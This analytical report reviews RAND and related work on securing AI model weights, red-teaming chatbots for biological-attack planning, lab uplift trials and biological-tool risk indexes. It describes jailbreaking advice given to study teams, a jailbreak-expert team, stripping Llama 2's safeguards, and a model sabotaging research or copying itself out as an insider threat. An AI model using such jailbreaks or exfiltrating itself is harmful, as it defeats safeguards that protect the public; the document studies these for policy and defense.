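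Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. RAND wants it for critical components, including the protocols that pass data between partitions. Proofs become much harder as a system grows, which is a good reason to build in as few features as possible, as RAND recommends. A proof also covers only what the specification includes, so a protocol could meet its specification and still reveal information through its timing if the specification omits timing.

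The authors admit that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make these data centers unsuitable for general use, and they recommend them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They say that builders could use proven technology today, but they also call for detailed design and prototyping. They are therefore claiming that the components exist, not that anyone has run such a facility.

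The SL5 Standard, a draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026), deals with the harder case of a company that is still developing a model and can't freeze its software because its researchers change the code all the time. It is written mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and rivals would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the model. RAND avoided relying on this kind of scenario in 2024, so the SL5 Standard is closer to what safety researchers originally worried about.

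Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connection, and inside it "weight enclaves" for the few systems that read the weights directly. Nobody can write code interactively in an enclave, and only tested and signed programs run there. Experiments designed by AI models run outside the enclaves in confined environments. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and a physical limit on outgoing data would hold back a thief even if every other defense failed. Anything above the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media. They concede that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, which companies increasingly want to do because a single site can run short of power.

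Several requirements also depend on chip security features and detection methods that don't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and that chipmakers' threat models don't cover physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so companies have to press chipmakers early. No known method reliably detects training data that a skilled attacker has tampered with, so the draft requires companies to hold outside data in isolation, screen it, and fund research on better methods.

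The draft sets five sensitivity levels for staff, modeled on government clearances. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas unescorted, and they must always go in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest approximation feasible for private companies, and they leave open whether it is enough without government help. A more serious weakness is that the company's own chief security officer or a site manager certifies that the building meets the rules. Government facilities of this kind answer to an outside authority, and a company under pressure to release a model has reason to be lenient with itself.

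The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft acknowledges contributions from Jason Clinton of Anthropic, OpenAI's security chief Dane Stuckey and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, though being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Yoav Tzfati, one of Thiergart's colleagues on the draft, worked on it as a fellow of MATS, a research program for people entering AI safety. The draft treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider, but it has no measures aimed specifically at such models and relies on defenses against states that also work against them.

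### NIST's draft and RAND's absence from it

NIST published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Special Publication 800-239), in July 2026, after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The draft, by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), starts from NIST's existing guidance for supercomputers and identifies what is different about AI. It divides a data center into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and covers threats including theft by insiders, tampering with chips and firmware, customers spying on each other through shared hardware, and model distillation.

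Guo and Tomlinson make basic recommendations. They advise operators to log queries and answers, check every user and device continuously, require human approval before a model goes into production, and plan for security from the start. Their draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, suppliers and staff to a related project. It sets no security levels and defines no classes of attacker, so an operator who follows it will have better security but won't know which attackers it could stop, as RAND's scale was designed to show.

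The draft's 50 references include nothing from RAND and don't include the SL5 Standard. They are mostly NIST's own publications, product pages and general explainers, along with an Anthropic post on distillation. Guo and Tomlinson share some ideas with RAND, such as limiting how fast data can leave a high-security center, but security engineers have long used that method, so the overlap isn't evidence that they borrowed it from RAND.

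NIST knew about RAND's work. According to NIST's agenda (2026), RAND's Jair Aguirre presented the SL3 standard at a workshop on 22 and 23 July, a month before RAND published it. Thiergart, Guo and Tomlinson spoke in the same session, and Tomlinson presented a separate framework for a security standard from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST opened the draft to public comment on 27 July, probably too soon after the workshop for it to have affected the draft. Comments closed on 25 September, so RAND's work could still affect the final version or Tomlinson's framework.

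Other outside groups also asked for a standard. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report that drew on consultations with 21 experts, found that no standard existed specifically for AI data centers and recommended developing one in phases, starting with current best practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examined how well existing standards, including Special Publication 800-53, suit centers that train frontier models. Because several groups were pressing for a standard, RAND can't claim much credit for NIST's decision to act.

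NIST's final version could matter more than RAND's own reports. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but lawyers at Wiley Rein note that earlier NIST publications became contract requirements and expect that this one may too.

### How secure the laboratories are now

In the most recent published judgment, from July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower insight levels. Since ISL2 includes the weight protections of SL2, this is roughly a guess that most of them have reached SL2. The team didn't inspect any company. The report's conclusion makes the vaguer claim that many AI developers have either adopted the measures of ISL1 and ISL2 or should be interested in doing so, which would be true even of a developer that had done nothing.

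Thiergart's May 2025 estimate, that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, is older but more specific. RAND designed its SL3 controls so that a company could put them in place within six to 12 months. If that is realistic, companies already working toward SL3 in May 2025 could have reached it before RAND's list appeared in August 2026, perhaps without announcing it. It is at least as likely that the estimate is optimistic or that companies put their effort elsewhere.

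The best evidence from a company is Anthropic's May 2025 report on its third safety level. It lists limits on data leaving the company's systems, controls on software changes, restrictions on what runs on staff computers, and two-person approval for sensitive actions. These measures resemble parts of RAND's SL3. Anthropic said its first implementation would almost certainly be imperfect.

The public evidence therefore suggests that the leading companies are at about SL2 and that at least one has parts of SL3. That evidence consists of expert estimates and one company's description of its own security, not independent inspections. SL5 is much further off, since the task force working toward it doesn't expect it to be an option for companies before 2028.

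## The 2023–24 red-team study of chatbots and biological attack planning

Protecting a model's weights matters most if the model could help someone do great harm. While Sella Nevo's team worked on its security levels, another RAND team tested whether chatbots could help people plan a biological attack with mass casualties. The team compared plans written with and without a chatbot and found no significant difference between them.

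### Who had made the claim

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee there was a "substantial" risk that within two to three years a chatbot could walk users through every step of making a bioweapon. According to Science|Business, he said this could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale attack. Two senators asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to investigate.

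The senators cited a classroom exercise at MIT that examined whether chatbots could help people without scientific training identify, obtain and release dangerous viruses. News coverage exaggerated the exercise. The Decoder, for example, titled its article *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, though nobody in the class created a virus. Jeff Alstott, who oversaw RAND's work in this area, also went further than his evidence when he testified to the Senate in September, before RAND had finished its own experiment.

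The claim rested on the theory that past attacks had failed because the attackers lacked knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s, had money and members but didn't understand the bacteria it was working with. If the theory is right, a patient and knowledgeable assistant could be very dangerous. Defenders also face higher costs. A university laboratory can recreate some dangerous viruses for about $100,000, while a vaccine can cost over $1 billion to develop.

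Testing this theory meant measuring uplift, which requires a comparison group. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest wanted to make such a comparison instead of collecting worrying chatbot answers. Christopher Mouton is an engineer, Caleb Lucas is a political scientist, and Ella Guest was then an AI policy fellow at RAND. Gifts and operating income paid for the study.

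### How the experiment worked

The participants were 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They worked in 15 teams of three, and each team played a group planning a biological attack.

The main experiment used twelve of these teams. Mouton and colleagues suggested that each include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models well. Some participants knew little about past biological attacks, which the organizers accepted because they wanted to find out whether a chatbot could supply the missing knowledge.

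The researchers wrote four scenarios, each with a location, target population, goal and resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region for its political allies, and a private military company preparing the way for a conventional war. Three teams worked on each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned one team to use only the internet, one to use the internet and a chatbot called model A, and one to use the internet and a chatbot called model B.

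Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write a plan. Participants could use only English-language sources and could not use printed material or the dark web. The organizers gave every team a short guide to working with an AI assistant, which included advice on jailbreaking, or writing prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

Four judges with expertise in biology rated the plans' biological feasibility, and four with expertise in security rated their operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 1 meant a plan had catastrophic flaws, 3 that it needed substantial revision, 5 that it had several modest flaws, 7 that it needed only moderate adaptation, and 9 that it was flawless.

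The judges followed the Delphi method, which RAND developed during the Cold War to combine expert opinions. They scored the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the judge who gave the lowest score explained their reasoning, followed by the judge who gave the highest. After the discussion, every judge submitted a final score.

Mouton and colleagues calculated each plan's viability score by multiplying its ratings for biology and operations and taking the square root. This gives unbalanced plans a lower score than an ordinary average would, which is sensible because an attack needs both parts to work. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37, compared with an average of 2.88.

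The judging had some weaknesses. Two judges worked at RAND and two were affiliated with Gryphon, and those two organizations also supplied all the participants. Mouton and colleagues don't say whether the judges knew which plans came from teams with a chatbot. Judges who knew might have scored those plans higher or lower.

### The scores, and what twelve teams can show

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
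|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the teams without one. Mouton and colleagues ran a t-test and got a p-value of 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance variation between teams would still produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. Neither of the two models differed significantly from the internet alone when the researchers tested them separately.

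None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Even the best of these twelve, at 5.11, had several flaws that needed attention.

With twelve teams, the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The scores in the table give a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from 1.25 points worse with a chatbot to 0.80 points better. A gain of 0.80 would raise the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3. For model A alone, the interval is much wider, from about 1.8 points worse to 2 points better, because only four teams used it. But the results make it very unlikely that chatbots raised the average score of teams like these to 7, which would have taken a gain of about 3.5 points.

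According to Mouton and colleagues, their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 points. That is roughly the smallest gap that would have been statistically significant. If chatbots had improved plans by exactly that much, the experiment would have missed the effect about half the time. Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which would have required a true gap of about 1.4 points.

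The researchers also estimated that detecting a gap of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, but their own figures suggest it would take about 16 times as many teams. Detecting that gap would require cutting the uncertainty in an average by a factor of about four. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, ten times as many teams would cut it by a factor of only about 3.2. Sixteen times as many would mean more than 190 teams, or nearly 600 participants.

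The closest thing to uplift was in operational feasibility, where teams with model A averaged 3.94 and teams with only the internet averaged 3.06. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and a researcher who tests several scores should expect one or two to look promising by chance. The chat logs did not clearly show that the advantage came from the model. The model A teams scored slightly lower on biology than the internet-only teams.

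### Who was on the team

The other three teams each worked on scenario 3 with a chatbot. Two of them, called crimson cells in the study, had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and the lowest of the 15 teams.

The crimson cells most closely matched the people in Amodei's warning, who lack expertise and get it from a chatbot. But every crimson cell had a chatbot. Their low scores show that a chatbot didn't make them competent, but Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether the cells would have done even worse without one. The main experiment therefore measured how much chatbots help teams that already include a biologist, which is somewhat different from the question that worried the Senate.

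The organizers added the last team, the black cell, after they saw other teams struggling to get useful answers. Its members were experts at jailbreaking but had no background in biology or operations. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest of any team. The comparison favors the black cell, though, because only four judges scored its plan and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put its score at about 4.7, below the best of the main teams.

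The black cell's chat logs and interviews suggest that its members did well because they read the published scientific literature carefully and understood it, not because of the chatbot. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a chatbot. Walsh (2024), who criticized the study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, agreed and considered this a valuable finding.

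Small differences in attitude also affected scores. The internet-only team on scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and scored 2.99, the lowest of the four internet-only teams. If it had matched the average of the other three, the chatbot teams would have trailed the internet-only teams by 0.40 points instead of 0.22.

The teams' accounts help explain the result. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users mostly went back to searching the web. One team said it saved time but offered nothing missing from the scientific literature. Model B answered more readily, but it gave information in small pieces that the teams had to check. Its users on scenario 1 were pleased with it and said they got the information they needed, yet their plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the twelve. Users can be wrong about whether a chatbot is helping them, which is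 a good reason to score the plans themselves.

Mouton and colleagues also compared their result with research on business consultants. On tasks that suited language models, consultants who used one produced work that was more than 40 percent higher in quality, but on a task beyond the models' abilities they were 19 percent less likely to reach the right answer. That might explain why the chatbot teams scored slightly lower, though with a p-value of 0.64 the difference may be due to chance.

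### Planning an attack and carrying it out

All of these scores reflect whether the judges thought a plan looked workable on paper. Nobody in the study grew anything. Carrying out a plan would have meant obtaining material, doing the laboratory work, producing enough and keeping it effective until its use. Mouton and colleagues expected this to be harder than planning. They cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared it to the difference between planning to win an Olympic medal and winning one.

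Part of the difficulty is tacit skill, which people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. Someone can follow a written laboratory procedure exactly and still fail without knowing which step went wrong. A chatbot could have helped Aum Shinrikyo a great deal if the group failed because it lacked facts, but much less if it failed because its members were poor at laboratory work.

Uplift in planning can therefore differ from uplift in execution. A chatbot might add nothing to a plan written by a team that includes a biologist, yet help a beginner in the lab work out why an experiment failed. It might write an excellent plan for someone who could never carry it out. RAND's experiment measured only planning, so it can't show whether chatbots help with execution. A laboratory trial addressed that question in 2026.

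The historical record fits the view that execution is hard. The Global Terrorism Database lists 209,706 attacks over about 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon. Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, or about nine in total. Mouton and colleagues give the share of attacks that were biological as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.017 percent. These figures don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of lack of interest, and almost none of the attackers had a chatbot.

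The National Academies reached a similar view of specialized biological design software, a different technology from chatbots. According to a University of Cambridge article, they found that such tools don't necessarily remove the barriers to turning a digital design into a physical organism.

### Two reports with different messages

RAND published the interim report on 16 October 2023, before it had results. The report's summary, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, warned that the kinds of attack that had failed for lack of information might succeed once AI could supply it. Mouton and colleagues reported that models had given no explicit instructions for making a weapon but had offered guidance that could help with planning, and they left the practical effect to future research. RAND's newsletter the next day, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?*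 (2023), described two worrying conversations before mentioning that the models might add nothing to what was already online.

Journalists mostly wrote about the conversations. Dark Reading's *Chatbot Offers Roadmap for How to Conduct a Bio Weapons Attack* (2023) claimed that jailbroken models could give in-depth, accurate instructions for such attacks, and that the experts had used an "uncensored" model. Both of RAND's models had safeguards, and the interim report did not address whether a plan based on their answers would work. Fast Company Middle East suggested that the report might be the most disturbing warning about AI so far. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that a chatbot might save a little time over a search engine but couldn't do the hard laboratory work.

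By January 2024, RAND had scores for teams that worked with and without a chatbot, and those without one had done equally well. This comparison changed how RAND judged the chatbot conversations. The final report includes conversations like those RAND had publicized in October, but describes them as "unfortunate" rather than harmful because they mostly repeated public information, some of it from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's website.

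RAND's public statements then went too far in the other direction. Its January newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), said that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack." The report is less certain in places. It calls attack planning beyond the models' abilities, which a test of twelve teams cannot establish, but it also concedes that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk."

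DailyAI (2024) presented the final report as confirmation of LeCun's view and a setback for effective altruists. The report supports his guess that chatbots add little to a search engine, but it doesn't test his main point, which was about laboratory work. Some people in the AI safety community who had shared the earlier warnings also shared the new result and praised the study. In September 2024, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) wrote that headlines about AI and bioweapons still gave the impression that any malicious person could now obtain a sophisticated weapon.

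The order of publication affected policy debate. The alarming interim report appeared two weeks before President Biden signed his executive order on AI, which listed help with biological weapons among the dangers of advanced models, and the more reassuring later report came nearly three months after he signed. No public evidence shows that the White House relied on the interim report, but officials who read it before the signing had not seen the later findings.

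The final report is also some evidence that RAND is independent of its donors. Open Philanthropy, one of those donors, took this danger seriously, but RAND still published a result that weakened the case for concern. The title of its press release said that current AI did not meaningfully increase the risk.

### Objections and replies

Walsh thought RAND had overstated its conclusion, because a test of planning can't show whether chatbots raise the risk of an attack. Mouton and colleagues had already limited their claim in the report, but RAND's public summaries often left that limit out.

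Walsh also pointed out that the same differences in score might have been significant with many more participants. Mouton and colleagues agreed that their sample was small and proposed ways to make larger studies affordable. For example, the judges had mostly agreed before they met, so future judges could work separately and discuss only the plans they disagreed about. Giving every team the same background information would remove some of the variation that hid any effect of the chatbots. They also proposed scoring plans on more than two criteria, which would partly address Walsh's complaint that two plans with the same score could fail for different reasons.

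Walsh wanted the models named so that other researchers could repeat the test and compare results. Mouton and colleagues kept them anonymous to avoid giving a misleading impression of any one product. Anonymity protects the companies, whose cooperation made secure access possible, but it makes the study much less useful to a regulator who wants to know which kinds of model are safe.

A week after RAND's final report, OpenAI published a test with a different design, in which people worked alone on a single scenario and graders scored how much of the necessary information they found. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Critics objected to OpenAI's statistical correction, without which the result would have been significant. Walsh noted that OpenAI's test, like RAND's, measured access to information rather than the ability to make a weapon. This is the most important limit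 of both studies, though OpenAI's involved many more separate responses, about 100.

The experiment also partly measured how well the models' safeguards worked, since Model A's refusals were one reason its users went back to the web. Someone with a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards, as Jeffrey Ladish's group did with Llama 2. Mouton and colleagues didn't test models without safeguards or with extra training for the task. They replied that such models might be less capable for now, but that future ones could be both more capable and less restricted. The black cell's experience suggests that getting past refusals would not have helped much in 2023, though this evidence comes from only one team.

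The study's most serious limitation is that its teams used models from the summer of 2023. Mouton and colleagues didn't try to measure how far those models were from being useful. They wrote that attack planning might lie just beyond the models' abilities or might always stay out of reach, and Mouton told reporters that future models could close the gap. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025), also at RAND, argued that models could already guide motivated users through developing biological weapons.

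## Testing AI for biological risk in 2025 and 2026

In January 2024 RAND reported that chatbots gave no measurable help with planning a biological attack. Less than 18 months later two RAND researchers, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, argued that models released in 2024 already raised the risk of biological weapons. Models had improved in the meantime, but Brent and McKelvey also asked a different question. They examined whether a chatbot could correctly explain what a weapon maker would have to do, whereas the earlier study compared people with and without a chatbot.

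### The case against tacit knowledge

Many safety assessments assume that making a biological weapon takes hands-on, or tacit, knowledge. Brent and McKelvey argue that this assumption is wrong and leads the assessments to understate the risk. They also argue that the usual tests overlook how much AI might help both beginners and people who already have some skill.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post about Brent and McKelvey's paper, traces the idea of tacit knowledge partly to Michael Polanyi, who argued that scientists rely on know-how passed on through practice as well as on explicit methods. If nobody can put that know-how into words, a chatbot can't supply it. Brent and McKelvey respond that so-called tacit knowledge consists of separate capabilities, each of which a model could describe. These "elements of success", as they call them, include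 acquiring materials and performing technical procedures.

Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned mostly from the internet. He had to choose between methods, work within practical limits and repeatedly fix unexpected problems. They claim that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

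They then conversed with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three accurately guided a user through producing live poliovirus from commercially bought synthetic DNA. They argue that the guidance would apply to other viruses, and that users could get it by giving a plausible, legitimate reason for asking.

Breivik's case is weaker support than it looks. He learned by practice, as people normally acquire tacit knowledge, so his case mainly shows that a determined person can acquire it without a teacher. He also did it without a chatbot, which suggests the barrier was already lower than many people thought but is hardly evidence that AI lowers it further.

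The conversations have no comparison group either, so they can't measure uplift, and like RAND's 2024 study they stop short of the laboratory.

Still, Brent and McKelvey make a strong point about earlier assessments. An assessor who assumes that a lack of hands-on skill will stop beginners has little reason to worry about accurate instructions, however good they get. The disagreement is about whether a chatbot's help with a failed experiment can replace practice, and conversations with a model can't settle that.

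*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), published six months before Brent and McKelvey's preprint, had already made much of the opposing case. It argues that models available at the time posed no immediate risk. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) took a position between the two, warning that AI could "soon" help people develop biological weapons but calling the evidence "limited and contested".

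RAND published the final version of Brent and McKelvey's paper on 31 December 2025 in a series for perspectives on policy questions, so the paper is better read as an argument by two researchers than as RAND's withdrawal of its 2024 finding. Brent and McKelvey called for better benchmarks in both versions but doubted that these would be enough. In June they wrote that it might already be too late to introduce them.

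### What benchmarks measure

In 2025, RAND worked on several biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Sunishchal Dev and other RAND researchers published a working paper that aimed to comprehensively benchmark what frontier models know about biology. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addressed the long time experts take to mark long answers.

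Persaud, McKelvey and colleagues asked a model for step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures and used software to grade its answers. The model could give relevant instructions, but the researchers wanted a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy before drawing firm conclusions. They also found it hard to write marking rules that dealt properly with clarity and the order of steps. An automatic grader can test each new model cheaply, which is useful because developers release models often, but an error in the grader would affect every score it produced.

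*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) says that frontier models match or beat human experts on tests of virology troubleshooting and some other subjects relevant to biological threats. Some developers added stronger safeguards because of those results.

A high score shows that a model has the knowledge and can state it when asked the right question. Experts usually write the questions, in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

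### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on whether chatbots help beginners in a laboratory comes from outside RAND. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that researchers at Active Site, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. It was the largest public trial of its kind.

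The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

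The five tasks were a proxy for reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants practiced measuring small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a virus commonly used in gene therapy and measured RNA. They received no protocol and had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small (p = 0.759). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 1.6 percent, or raised it to about 17 percent.

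The interval is so wide because almost all participants failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added after the fact. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest harm, no effect and a substantial gain, though the estimated chance of some benefit is about 85 percent. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. The researchers conclude that models of mid-2025 gave a modest benefit, which seems a fair reading, though it would also be reasonable to call the result inconclusive.

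The cell culture results bear directly on tacit knowledge. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, so the researchers expected it to be hard without a teacher. Still, 55.3 percent of the internet-only group managed it, as did 68.8 percent of the group with AI. This supports Brent and McKelvey's view that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that beginners learn these skills better by watching someone than by reading a description.

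AI was less useful where the knowledge was explicit. In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose fragments and reagents, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI ordered materials sooner, but were no more likely to order the correct ones. So one of the main obstacles was getting accurate technical information, which both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge had tended to assume a chatbot could provide. Newer models may well do better, because software can check this kind of information.

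Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project, so a real attacker would face obstacles that they didn't. But an attacker might also have more time, more practice with AI and a better model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

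The trial also had indirect ties to RAND. Luca Righetti of METR, RAND's partner in the Canary project, was one of the senior authors. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on the methods of such trials that two trial authors, Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal, wrote with Ella Guest, who had worked on RAND's 2024 study. Two funders, the biosecurity grantmaker Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, each had a representative on the advisory board. The companies would presumably have welcomed a reassuring result. But the team registered its main measure before the participants started work and its analysis plan before anyone knew who was in which group, which left little room to adjust the outcome.

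### The Global Risk Index

The risk comes from specialized biological tools as well as chatbots. Scientists use these tools, which are models trained on biological data, to predict how a mutation will change a virus, for example, or to design a new protein. Toby Webster and colleagues at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025 to find out which of these tools most need attention.

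Rules written for chatbots don't fit biological tools well. Zakaria (2026), one of Webster's co-authors, explains in her *Global Risk Index* slides that those rules focus on refusing dangerous requests and filtering what a model writes, while a biological tool works directly on genetic sequences and protein structures. Many developers also need only modest computing power to build such a tool, so controls on chips would miss them. The lower compute threshold for biological models ended when President Biden's order did.

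The team defined eight categories of tool, including viral vector design, protein engineering, prediction of pathogen properties and the automation of experiments. It searched each category and found 1,131 tools in 76 countries, by Zakaria's count. (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, gives 1,107 for what is apparently the same analysis.) The team then picked 57 tools that represented the frontier and scored each on how useful its capabilities would be for misuse and on how mature and available it is. A composite of those scores determined the tool's color rating.

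| Rating | Tools | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | High priority for measures to reduce the risk |
| Amber | 15 | Needs case-by-case review |
| Neither | 29 | No immediate action |

It makes sense to count availability as well as capability, because a powerful tool that its developers keep private is less urgent than a slightly weaker one that anyone can download. At least eight of the 13 red tools, more than 60 percent, are open source, and their developers can't recall the copies that people already have. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

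The index is useful for choosing which tools deserve deeper assessment, including interactive tests, and Zakaria recommends it for that purpose. A red rating isn't an estimate of how likely an attack is, or of whether someone without training could get the tool to work. The 57 tools were chosen because they were advanced, so the results don't show that nearly a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous.

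Outsiders can't easily check the ratings because the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. Withholding the names was probably the right decision, since a public list of the most dangerous free tools would help people who want to misuse them. But it also means a developer whose tool is rated red can't publicly dispute the rating, and other scientists can't say whether they would have scored the tool differently.

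RAND is now building a successor that it will update continuously. A one-time index would quickly go out of date in such a fast-growing field. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes plans to publish summaries on a public website and share more detailed assessments only with trusted governments. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate their own tool's risk, but says that a result won't amount to a safety certificate.

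### Canary and the tests of AI agents

Biological tools usually require expertise, which has kept many people from misusing them. An AI agent, a model that can plan a task and operate software by itself, might remove that obstacle. RAND has been testing whether it does, among other questions, with money from the Audacious Project.

Canary, RAND's joint project with METR, aims to evaluate models before developers release them and to share the methods and results with other researchers. METR brings experience in testing what models can do without supervision, and RAND brings expertise in policy research and biosecurity. Of the roughly $38 million raised for Canary, METR expected about $17 million to support its own work, leaving about $21 million for the rest of the project. In RAND's *Canary*, Jason Matheny calls it the first RAND project to assess frontier AI systems "while still in development".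 Evaluations at that stage can still change what a company does. Results published a year after release, as with RAND's chatbot study, mostly come too late for that.

Lead author Jeffrey Lee, a former RAND technology fellow, and colleagues tested seven models working as agents. Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, who already supported RAND's AI work, were among those who funded the report through the Audacious Project.

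In the first test, agents had to choose the right biological tool for a job. All seven could do this when the question was general, such as which tool designs proteins, and many scored around 80 percent. All of them did worse when the question was set in a realistic scenario where the tool was one part of a longer project.

In the second test, agents had to use two tools on simple tasks: EVEscape, which predicts which mutations would let a virus escape the immune system, and ESM3, which designs proteins. The targets were proteins from influenza and Lassa virus, and a harmless fluorescent protein. Agents could run both tools, but most couldn't do so correctly every time, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. The researchers also varied how much biology they put in the instructions, to imitate users with more or less knowledge, and found that extra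 detail didn't reliably help.

The most advanced closed models often refused tasks, or a filter stopped them, especially when the task involved viral proteins. Their results therefore partly reflect their safeguards, as in RAND's 2023 experiment. Lee and colleagues found that refusals did not explain the lower scores on the realistic scenarios, because models that answered nearly everything also did worse on them.

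These tests show whether an agent can take the first steps on a computer. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents "may" make the tools easier for nonexperts to use. They are right to be cautious, because no nonexperts took part and nobody made anything in a laboratory. The peer review was also not very independent, because one of the two reviewers, Zakaria, wrote the Global Risk Index with Barbara Del Castello, a co-author of the report. This does little to answer the House Science Committee leaders who had called AI safety findings "often self-referential".

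In RAND's interview *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, dated 23 July 2026, CAST director Sella Nevo said that when RAND started testing models three years earlier, the models "couldn't really do much". He said they can now work with cloud labs, whose equipment customers control over the internet, "end to end, with no humans involved", to design and make a variety of potentially concerning products. He added that RAND's evaluations show models getting closer to being able to synthesize pathogens on their own.

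If that is right, it matters more than anything in the published tests. An agent that can operate a cloud lab doesn't need the user to have manual skill, so the dispute about tacit knowledge would matter much less. The cloud lab's staff and customer checks would be among the main remaining barriers. The Hong trial would also be a poor guide, since it measured how well people do lab work by hand.

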